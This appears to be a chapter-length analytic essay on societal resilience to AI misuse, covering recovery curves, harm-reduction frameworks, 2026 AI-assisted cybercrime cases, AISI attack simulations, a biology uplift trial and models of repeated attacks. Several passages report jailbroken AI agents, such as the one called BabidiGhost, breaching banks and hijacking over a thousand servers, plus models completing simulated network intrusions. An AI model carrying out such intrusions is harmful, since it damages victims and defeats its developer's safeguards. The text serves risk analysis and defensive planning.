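By this measure, the attack with the smaller initial effect causes 50 percent more loss. A hospital can therefore reduce its losses either by making its systems harder to damage or by repairing them faster. Halving either the drop or the repair time would cut the loss from the 40 percent attack to 1 function-day.

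The total loss also depends on how recovery proceeds. If staff can restore nothing until day 10 and then restore everything at once, the 40 percent attack causes a loss of 4 function-days instead of 2. An estimate based only on the initial damage and the date of full recovery can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

But the measure can also rank attacks wrongly, because it treats every lost unit of function as equally bad. If the hospital must turn ambulances away whenever it falls below 70 percent of normal function, the 10 percent attack never forces it to do so. The 40 percent attack cuts function to 60 percent, and at a recovery rate of 4 percentage points a day, the hospital turns ambulances away for two and a half days. People might die as a result, even though this attack causes the smaller loss in function-days. Many systems have similar thresholds. For example, a power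 grid may fail completely if it loses a few more lines than it can tolerate.

Deaths don't appear on the curve unless they reduce the service's output. The curve also doesn't show who bears the loss, since a 10 percent drop could mean that every patient waits slightly longer or that a tenth of patients get no treatment. If some function never returns, the area keeps growing and the analyst has to choose an arbitrary date to stop counting. The simple triangle assumes that no further attack happens before repairs are finished. Function-days are still useful for comparing two plans to protect the same service, but they are a poor way to compare a power cut with an epidemic.

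### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

The recovery curve starts when the damage does, but people can interrupt an attack much earlier. Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* traces harm through five steps. Someone develops an AI system, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Safety training and restrictions on release act on the first two steps. The framework is mainly about what society can do once a capability has spread. People can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the wider impact.

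Election manipulation shows how this works. Suppose developers build a system that convincingly imitates faces and voices, and it spreads until a small group of activists can get it. The activists use it to make recordings of a candidate confessing to bribery, and send different versions to different kinds of voters. The initial harm occurs when voters form a false belief about the election that they wouldn't otherwise have held. A fake that nobody believes does no harm at this step, even if millions see it. The wider impact is that the wrong candidate may win and people may stop trusting elections. Politicians can also exploit the confusion by dismissing a genuine recording as fake.

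Avoidance means trying to prevent the activists from using the system this way. Governments can make it a crime, within the limits of free speech, and social media companies can require proof that each account belongs to a human. Defence means trying to keep voters from believing the fakes that some people will make anyway. Media companies can attach records of where a video came from, platforms can label suspected fakes or show corrections beside them, and schools can teach people to be more sceptical.

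Remedies come after voters have been fooled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests procedures for telling the public and the media that some content was synthetic. An impartial investigation might restore some trust. In extreme cases, a country can hold the election again. Malawi did this in 2020 after a court annulled the previous year's presidential election over irregularities unrelated to AI.

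Rerunning an election is a drastic remedy, and it would be hard to know when to use it. Suppose a candidate wins by 5,000 votes and 200,000 voters heard the fake confession. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so the fake decided the result if it switched more than 2,500 votes. Investigators could hardly measure such a small effect, only 1.25 percent of those who heard the fake, with confidence. If courts never annul elections, the wrong winner may govern for years. But annulling them too readily gives attackers a new way to disrupt elections, since a court might annul a result even when the fake changed no votes. For elections, defence beforehand therefore seems much more useful than a remedy afterwards.

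One weakness of the framework is that it doesn't include noticing the harm as its own step, although labels, corrections and investigations all require someone to notice it. Bernardi addresses this separately by describing resilience as the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out.

The word "remedy" can also mislead, because many remedies need preparation. A hospital's backup generator counts as one, since it limits the effects after attackers have cut the power, but somebody has to install it before the attack. Spending on such preparation looks small next to spending on AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions grants from the UK's AI Security Institute worth up to £4 million in total for projects to protect societal systems. Private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. (The OpenAI Foundation has pledged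 far more than the institute, $25 billion, but for a group of causes of which AI resilience is only one.)

### Does society learn from small harms?

Trial and error, which Wildavsky defended, is meant to let people learn from small harms how to prevent large ones. Road safety is an encouraging example. Deaths rose with the number of cars for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of cars kept growing. Bernardi credits seatbelts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving.

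But car crashes were unusually easy to learn from. They were frequent and visible, each one killed few people, and their causes stayed much the same from year to year. Even so, decades passed and a great many people died before the death toll began to fall.

Floods and droughts are a harder test, because the next one can be much bigger than the last. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) examined 45 pairs of events, each pair in the same area. Better risk management generally reduced the damage from the second event. But when the second event was much more hazardous than the first, it almost always did more damage. There were only two exceptions, which Kreibich and colleagues attribute to better governance and high investment.

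Kreibich gave two reasons in an account published by GFZ, a German geoscience research centre. Dams and reservoirs work only up to the size of event engineers designed them for. People also tend to prepare for the kind of event they have already experienced, and only after it happens. If AI misuse is similar, a society that has suffered many small attacks may become good at handling them but remain unprepared for a large one.

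Developers can also learn less from AI incidents than aviation can from plane crashes. Aviation authorities send specialists to investigate crashes and publish what they find. The AI Incident Database is modelled on aviation's databases but relies mainly on news reports, which rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid the same mistake. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines the database's 962 incidents. The database's editors had tried to get the missing detail by collecting official responses from the organisations involved, but found them for only 5.8 percent of new incidents.

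Society may respond to deliberate misuse even when it can't identify the culprit. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, produced the greatest demand for a response and for new laws. But passing a law that bans something is different from learning how the attack succeeded.

People can go a long time without learning from a harm because nobody notices it or because investigators blame the wrong cause. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately infected 751 people with salmonella. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and learned of the attack only about a year later. Better hygiene is a sensible response to an accident, but it does little to stop the same group from attacking again. Investigators could make similar mistakes with AI if they take an attack for a software fault,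 or blame AI for something an attacker did without it.

A "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alerts the world to a greater danger, may not make developers more careful, although many people expect it to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build highly capable AI. In the model, learning that a disaster would be worse than they thought does not by itself make developers slow down. Developers who think their own system is safer than a rival's may even speed up to finish first. The disaster helps only if it changes what developers stand to gain or lose, for example by leading regulators to make them liable for harm. Because the model is simplified, this result shows how a warning could fail, not how often it will. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how warning shots lead to useful changes as an open research question, and notes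 that people interpret the evidence of AI risk differently.

### The climber argument

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, raise a stranger possibility. They imagine a climber who is bound to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be better to refuse. They argue that measures to make AI safer could work like the chalk. The argument has four premises:

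1. A safety failure will happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they postpone it.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not adopt the safety measures. One could reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because safety measures depend on fallible people and must work almost perfectly, while causing damage doesn't require that precision.

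I think the more vulnerable part is the focus on the first failure.

In the paper's own example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is clearly the right choice because it saves 2,000 lives, even though the first attack then hits the town and is 15 times deadlier.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that this case assumes the village's fate has no effect on the town's. If the destruction of the village would prompt the town to defend itself, the calculation changes. Their reply can be made precise. Losing the village costs 2,000 lives, so it would reduce expected deaths only if it cut the town's chance of destruction by more than 2,000 in 30,000, or about 7 percentage points. (This leaves the city aside, along with the question of whether anyone may sacrifice the villagers.)

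The climber argument therefore depends heavily on what happens after an early failure. Refusing the climber chalk protects her if a low fall ends the climb or teaches her to stop, but does much less if she gets up and finds another way to the top. Similarly, an early AI disaster prevents a later one only if it slows the growth of AI's power or leads to better defences. The evidence from floods and AI incidents suggests that nobody should count on either, so the argument is a weak reason to leave out safeguards and let small attacks succeed.

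The argument is more useful for distinguishing between kinds of protection. A climber's chalk only delays the fall, while a net makes a fall from any height less harmful. A safeguard that blocks every attack until someone finds a way round it is somewhat like chalk, and offline backups are more like a net. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures to limit damage can be valuable, but doubt they can keep up with very powerful AI. They compare repair to cancelling the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, which takes far more precision than throwing the stone.

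That comparison fits some harms better than others. Engineers can restore a computer system from a clean backup without tracing and reversing each change the attacker made. Nobody can restore a population this way during an epidemic, because doctors have to treat each patient and some patients will die.

A society can also practise without waiting for a real attack. Hospitals can rehearse a week without computers, and election officials can rehearse their response to a fake confession released just before a vote. Organisers can make these exercises harsher than any attack so far, to prepare people for larger events than they are likely to have experienced.

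## Estimating the damage one person can do with AI

Planners of such an exercise have to decide how large an attack to rehearse. If the estimate is too low, a hospital practises for three days without computers and then has to manage for three weeks, while too high an estimate diverts money from patients to preparing for an unlikely disaster. Planners need the worst plausible loss, which is the most damage one actor misusing AI could credibly cause given the obstacles that remain. The gravest kinds of AI misuse haven't happened, so analysts have to build this estimate from smaller pieces they can check.

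### From the attack to the loss

The work has five stages:

1. Name the attack. "AI-enabled cybercrime" is too broad to estimate, but "one person steals customer records from many small firms and demands money" is narrow enough.
2. List the steps that the attacker has to complete.
3. Mark the steps that AI makes easier.
4. Find the step that still limits the attacker.
5. Estimate the worst plausible loss, given that limit.

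For computer attacks, much of the second stage already exists. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. But the catalogue had no entry for an AI system that runs a whole attack and changes course without a person directing it, and Anthropic thinks using such a system distinguishes the most dangerous actors. An analyst who considers each step separately could miss the effect of combining them.

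The fourth stage matters because an attack usually fails if any one of its steps fails. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A novice with a 50 percent chance at each of the first two steps and a 5 percent chance at the third would succeed 1.25 percent of the time. If AI raised the first two chances to 90 percent, the total would rise to about 4 percent, and even perfect help with those steps could not raise it above 5 percent. Raising only the third chance to 50 percent would bring the total to 12.5 percent. A model may therefore add much more danger by giving modest help with the hardest part of an attack than by giving excellent help with the easy parts.

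This arithmetic assumes the attacker tries only once. Someone who can fail a thousand times without consequence will eventually get past a step that has a 1 percent chance of success, so the limiting step protects people best when each failure uses up the attacker's money or time, or puts them at risk of arrest.

The last stage takes judgement. Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the security company Gambit found that one attacker had stolen the details of more than 600,000 valid cards from two companies in 2026. If criminals could take $1,000 from each card (the amounts per card here are invented), the loss would be $600 million. But banks block odd payments and cancel stolen cards, so perhaps criminals could take $300 from one card in ten, or $18 million in all. The worst plausible loss lies somewhere between an ordinary loss, calculated with typical values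 for every factor, and the total from using the worst value for every factor, which would almost never occur. Analysts should state which obstacles they are counting on, so that others can revise the figure if one of them disappears.

### What the attacker could have done anyway

An estimate of the total loss doesn't show how much of it is due to AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk without it. The paper covers open-weight models, but the method works for any model. The analyst first identifies a threat, then asks how large the risk is without the model and how well existing defences deal with it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk and considers how easily defenders could adapt.

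For a single attempt, this can be written as:

Marginal risk = (p₁ × L₁) − (p₀ × L₀),

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, L is the loss if it does, and 1 and 0 stand for an attacker with and without the model. Suppose an attack on a clinic has a 2 percent chance of success and would cost £1 million. With the model, the chance is 6 percent and the cost £1.5 million. The expected loss per attempt rises from £20,000 to £90,000, so the marginal risk is £70,000.

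The clinic still has to plan for a loss of £1.5 million, because it must recover from the whole attack, not only the part AI contributed. Marginal risk is therefore the wrong measure for deciding how much to spend on backups, though it is the right one for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse left out part of this comparison. For example, showing that a chatbot will explain something dangerous proves little if a person could find the same explanation with a search engine. They thought the evidence was much stronger for fake sexual images, where open models had clearly made abuse easier.

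Crime statistics rarely separate the harm AI adds from the total. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, people reported $20.9 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2025, of which $893 million, or about 4 percent, had a known link to AI. The loss AI added could be lower, because some of those victims would have believed a scam written by a person. It could also be higher, because other people lost money to AI-assisted fraud without realising AI was involved.

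### AI-assisted crime in 2026

The Seoul extortion case allows a rough comparison of one attacker before and after he adopted AI. The alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old without an IT degree, worked in penetration testing from 2019 to 2022, so he is a poor example of a novice. Segye Ilbo nonetheless presented the case as a sign that anyone can now hack, in an article headlined *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*.

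Police say the group used generative AI against 60 of its roughly 90 victims. If all 60 attacks came after he adopted it in late August, the group went from about 30 victims in nearly a year to 60 in about seven weeks, around 15 times its earlier rate. That is a large increase, though AI may not explain all of it, since he was also gaining experience and had started attacking a wider range of organisations indiscriminately.

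The group demanded 360 million won from 38 of the victims, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Only one is known to have paid, and it sent 300,000 won ($226), the broadcaster SBS reported, as cited in Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*. Police were still checking whether other victims had paid in secret. AI had made it easier to break in, but getting victims to pay was now the limiting step. The group still relied on people for that, and an accomplice used Telegram to recruit them to phone and text the victims' employees, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. The investigation began when one victim complained in June and ended with the ringleader's arrest in October.

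A second case involves someone with much less skill. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* summarises an investigation by SOCRadar, a company that tracks computer criminals. A French speaker whom SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost gave an AI agent 1,801 orders in misspelled French over nine days and left the technical work to it. The targets were more than 50 organisations and datasets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. Of the 14 that SOCRadar examined closely, the agent fully breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four, and only gathered information on the other five.

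SOCRadar then analysed a second server and found a much bigger operation. Its *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that the agent took over 1,093 servers in four weeks, all running the data analysis program Metabase. The agent had targeted 19,979 such servers, and the recorded bill for its AI model was about $27, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers*. That is about 2.5 cents per hijacked server, though the operator may have had other costs.

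The attacks on South Korean banks are harder to judge because investigators had not identified the attacker. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that officials suspected a Chinese tool called ARTEX and had traced the attacks to 33 internet addresses with links to at least 12 countries.

| Case | Targets | Breaches | Known loss | What ended it |
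|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul extortion group | Not reported | About 90 organisations, 60 of them with AI (alleged) | 8.2 million records; 300,000 won in known payments | Seven arrests, July to October |
| BabidiGhost | Over 50 organisations and datasets; 19,979 Metabase servers | Of 14 targets examined, two fully and three partly; 1,093 servers | About 10 gigabytes of data in the first investigation | The AI provider revoked access on 14 November, but the operation did not stop there |
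| South Korean banks | Not reported | At least seven institutions | Data of 67,000 to 68,000 people | Unknown; police were still investigating in late October |
| Card thief found by Gambit | 105 waves of attack in five days | At least 27 organisations in those five days | Over 600,000 valid cards | Still active on 22 September |

Many other attacks also used ARTEX, an open-source program released in July 2026 that uses AI models to test whether a network is secure. It works just as well for people without permission to test the network. The FBI issued a notice about it in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the tool has no AI model of its own and connects to other companies' models. Some attackers who used it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI thinks it lets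 people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and lets small groups run several at once.

ARTEX's creator removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but other people had already copied it, and its use continued. In December, The Hacker News reported in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) that researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, about 90 percent of which first appeared after the removal. Some may belong to legitimate testers, so the number of criminals using ARTEX is unknown.

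### Targets and victims

Reports of AI-assisted attacks often give the number of targets, which can be far larger than the number of victims. In October, attackers compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and used it to try to reach its customers. Infosecurity Magazine describes this as enabling access to more than 2,250 customer environments. The FBI's own statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers only to "attempted authentication". iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress had found at least 162 compromised, or about 7 percent. (Microsoft attributed the attack to a group aligned with China, so it probably falls outside the definition of a misuse actor.)

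The proportions are similar in two other cases. BabidiGhost took over 5.5 percent of the Metabase servers it targeted. According to iAfrica, a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4.5 percent. Some breaches probably remain undiscovered, but counting every target in these three cases as a victim would overstate the known damage by a factor of 14 to 22. The same caution applies to a report that AI agents attacked more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* notes that the figure counts targets and that nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them.

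Counting only confirmed attacks creates the opposite problem, because victims are much more likely to notice and investigate an intrusion than a failed attempt. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five confirmed attacks in Switzerland using AI agents succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. This count is better evidence that such attacks can succeed than of how often they do.

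Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, found that in the first half of 2026 AI mostly added to techniques that attackers already used. SOCRadar found that BabidiGhost's agent got in through weak passwords, unpatched programs and other neglected openings, and used no previously unknown software flaws. An expert could have exploited any of these openings without AI, but would have taken far longer to search 20,000 servers for them.

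For this kind of attacker, the limiting step is often finding a badly protected victim, and AI has made that search very cheap. Gambit put the average AI cost of examining one target at $25.46. Strong organisations mostly hold out. One cryptocurrency exchange, for example, withstood more than 180 of BabidiGhost's attack programs. In the worst plausible case, therefore, one person would probably do moderate damage to thousands of weak organisations at once.

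The losses so far may also understate what was possible, because these criminals mostly wanted data. Someone who controls a thousand servers could instead destroy what is on them. An estimate of the worst plausible loss has to include that kind of attack, and the damage would depend heavily on whether the victims had working backups.

### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests can show what a model is capable of before attackers have used it in a crime. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 14 hours' work for a human expert. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that, with the same computing budget, OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) completed 9.8. The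 best single run reached step 22. In April 2026, AISI announced that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

The researchers also found that using ten times as much computation improved the models' performance by up to 59 percent, and an attacker needs no technical skill to do this. The models did much worse on a second simulation, of an industrial control system, where none of those in the original study completed more than three of the seven steps.

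Nobody was defending the networks in AISI's simulation, so an AI agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, staff or security software might notice the intruder, disconnect the machine and change the passwords, which could stop the attack partway through. AISI therefore did not claim that Mythos Preview could defeat a well-defended network.

How much this omission matters depends on the victim. The FBI says that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may trigger alerts, but that its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. A small firm that read its alerts the morning after a three-hour attack would be not much better off than the undefended network in the simulation. A bank with people on watch all night has a better chance of responding in time.

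The tests can also understate the danger. AISI gave each model a single network to attack, but a criminal can try thousands and only needs to break into the weakest. A model with a 1 percent chance of breaking into any one network would probably fail a test against a single network, but if it attacked 20,000, it would break into 200 on average.

### The evidence on biology

A novice who wanted to cause an epidemic would face different obstacles. Text and advice are easy for AI to provide, but laboratory work takes practical skill, and each failed attempt costs time and materials. Many biosecurity researchers therefore think that laboratory work is a limiting step. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI eases it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

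In a randomised trial between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the work involved in producing a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent), so the trial found no benefit from AI on this measure.

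But the trial had too few successes to rule out an important effect. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates, so the AI might have cut the chance of success by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. In a separate analysis that pooled the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A small benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial is weak evidence for it, since the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results.

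The trial is useful evidence about ordinary novices using AI models from mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or people with years to practise. It also can't show what later models add, and no comparable trial has tested those models in a laboratory.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 without such proof, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic, for instance, applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 that May without having established that the model needed them. Saying that such help cannot be ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying that it happens, and is compatible with the trial's result. A company may reasonably act on the weaker claim when the possible loss is an epidemic.

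The best available figures for the overall risk are forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, the chance would be 3 percent at the lower rate and 14 percent at the higher one. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the experts' median estimate came back down to 0.4 percent a year.

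The experts mostly expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in April 2025. The experts made their forecasts before the trial, whose results suggest that a model's high score on a written test does not easily translate into a novice's success in the lab. Some of them might lower their estimates after seeing those results, so the annual risk is not necessarily 1.5 percent now.

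Even the lower forecast is far above what a safety regulator would tolerate. The more lenient of the two limit lines described earlier would allow an accident with 100,000 deaths once in 10 million years. The lower forecast, 0.3 percent a year, is 30,000 times that rate. The comparison is loose because the criterion was designed for a single industrial site, but it does show that, if the experts are roughly right, the world already faced a serious risk before AI added to it.

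### Attacks before AI

Past attacks give a sense of what small groups have done with other tools. In 2001, letters containing anthrax, posted to American politicians and journalists, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone in sending them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

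If the FBI was right, Ivins had the expertise, materials and workplace that most people lack, so an AI model would have helped him very little. People worry instead that AI could give many others something like his knowledge, even though they would still lack his laboratory.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, shows how far an organised group can fall short of its plans. It had thousands of members, plenty of money and trained scientists. In 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and leaving thousands more in need of medical care. Its several earlier attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. A month after the subway attack, the Oklahoma City bombing, mainly the work of two American men with no such resources, killed 168 people. Money and ambition are therefore poor guides to the worst plausible loss unless the analyst also knows which step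 limited the attacker.

Aum's failures offer little reassurance, because we can't infer from them how a similar group would do today. If its biological work failed because of errors that a good adviser could have caught, AI might remove the obstacle that saved people, but AI might help less if the cause was haste and poor practical work. Aum was so chaotic that historians can find evidence for both explanations.

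The Morris worm of 1988 is the closest precedent for one person using a computer to cause harm that spreads by itself. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. It infected perhaps 6,000 computers, often estimated at a tenth of those connected at the time. Estimates of the damage ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. Morris apparently didn't intend serious damage, but the program reinfected the same machines so often that they became unusable.

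Morris caused more harm than he meant to. Analysts can easily overlook this possibility in the fifth stage of the procedure, and if they consider only what an attacker wants to achieve, they will underestimate attacks that do more damage than intended. Someone with little skill who tells an AI agent to spread as widely as it can may have even less idea than Morris did of how far it will spread.

### Why the past does not set a ceiling

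Deaths from terrorism follow a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would predict. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) showed this by examining attacks around the world since 1968. Planners therefore can't rely on taking the average loss from past attacks, adding a margin and preparing for that. This method works for quantities such as human height, where the tallest person ever measured was 272 centimetres and the next record-holder will probably be only slightly taller.

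In a later analysis, *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013), Clauset and Woodard found that attacks with at least 10 deaths fit a power law. Roughly, if an attack kills at least 10 people, the chance that it kills at least x is:

P(x or more deaths) = (x / 10)^−1.4

An attack with 10 times as many deaths is therefore about 25 times rarer. By the same formula, the average attack in this group kills 35 people, but about 1 in 630 kills 1,000 or more, and those attacks account for roughly 16 percent of all the deaths. A planner could observe several hundred attacks without seeing one that large and wrongly conclude that 35 was a good guide to how many people the next attack would kill.

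A future attack could also be deadlier than any so far. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, several times as many as any earlier terrorist attack in the data. Clauset and Woodard estimated that there had been an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack that deadly between 1968 and 2007, so the event was somewhat unlikely but consistent with the pattern of smaller attacks. If the same pattern holds for larger ones, an attack that breaks the record has nearly a 40 percent chance of killing at least twice as many people as the previous record.

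Suppose the frequency of terrorist attacks exactly met the regulator's limit at 50 deaths. By the formula, the frequency at 5,000 deaths would still satisfy the gentler of the two limit lines, but it would exceed the steeper one by a factor of about 16. A society that is especially averse to large disasters therefore can't assume that making small attacks rare enough also makes large ones rare enough.

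There are good reasons not to extrapolate the formula too far. Other heavy-tailed curves also fit the data reasonably well, which is why Clauset and Woodard's estimate has such a wide range. The curve must eventually bend downwards, since an attack's death toll can't exceed the world's population. The data also include attacks by both lone attackers and large organisations. The September 2001 attacks took 19 hijackers and a support network, so the limit for one person acting alone may well be lower.

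AI could change the curve. Clauset's data come mostly from bombs and guns, whose effects stop soon after the attack. If AI helps one person do what used to take an organisation, individuals may no longer be limited to less damage than organisations can do. If AI instead helps mainly with thefts like those of 2026, it could lead to far more victims but hardly any deaths.

An analyst should look for a physical limit on the damage before relying on statistics. A theft from one bank, for example, can't exceed what the bank holds. For a self-spreading program or disease, the limit is everything it can reach, which may be too high to be useful for planning. In those cases, giving a range of losses, with the chance that an attack exceeds each one, is more honest than naming a single worst case.

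## Counting attackers and repeated attacks

The worst plausible loss is an estimate for a single attacker. A society that could recover from that loss might still not cope if many people could cause it. Suppose an attack leaves one city without running water for a week. Engineers from other cities can help with repairs, and tankers can bring in water in the meantime. If attackers do the same to 40 cities in a month, most cities will need their engineers and tankers at home.

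### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it polices and governs itself. At present, no government can reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, countries cannot dependably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

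Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. During the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15 percent or less. An attack could therefore be far worse than anything a society would accept and still fall well short of this threshold.

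Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way for anyone to cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove all the glass and metal from circulation. Hundreds of people acting independently might each destroy a city, and the combined damage could destroy civilisation.

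Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would behave in ways that destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Their motives might include hatred, revenge, delusions or curiosity. He calls it a Type-1 vulnerability when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that this group makes devastation extremely likely. This can arise when moderate harm is extremely easy to cause or extreme harm is moderately easy to cause.

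Two of Bostrom's other examples show that the more destructive an attack is, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. In the first, five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb with a year's work. A well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous, but he thinks most cities would probably survive. In the second, the same team could spend the year making a disease that kills billions after a single release. He calls this "moderately easy bio-doom" and expects that it would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one team has to succeed.

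"Moderate" harm here means something like the loss of a city. AI-assisted theft is already easy, but each theft does far less damage than that. World output is over $100 trillion a year. If the average attack cost $10 million (an invented figure), criminals would need to carry out about five million attacks a year to halve world output.

### How many attacks a society can repair

Repeated attacks can overwhelm a society long before they devastate civilisation. A simple model shows how. All its inputs are invented:

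- An AI system has 100 million users.
- One user in a million attempts a serious attack each year, which makes 100 attempts.
- One percent of attempts succeed, so the society should expect one successful attack a year.
- Repairing the damage takes the society's whole response capacity for three months.

If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 percent. On average, repairs use a quarter of the response capacity. More generally:

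Load = users × share who try × chance of success × repair time in years

A load of 1 means responders are always busy. Above 1, they fall further behind every year. If the chance of success rises from 1 to 10 percent, perhaps because a more capable model becomes available, the society should expect ten successful attacks a year, and the load rises to 2.5. Responders can deal with only four attacks a year, so six more go unrepaired each year. After five years, 30 attacks await repair. Even if the attacks then stopped, clearing the backlog would take seven and a half years.

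Serious delays start before the load reaches 1, because attacks come at random and some arrive while responders are still busy with an earlier one. The waiting times below come from a standard queueing formula, on the assumption that responders deal with one attack at a time.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected attacks a year | Capacity used | Average wait before repairs start |
|---|---|---|---|
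| 1 percent | 1 | 25 percent | 2 weeks |
| 3 percent | 3 | 75 percent | 4.5 months |
| 3.6 percent | 3.6 | 90 percent | 13.5 months |
| 10 percent | 10 | 250 percent | Grows every year |

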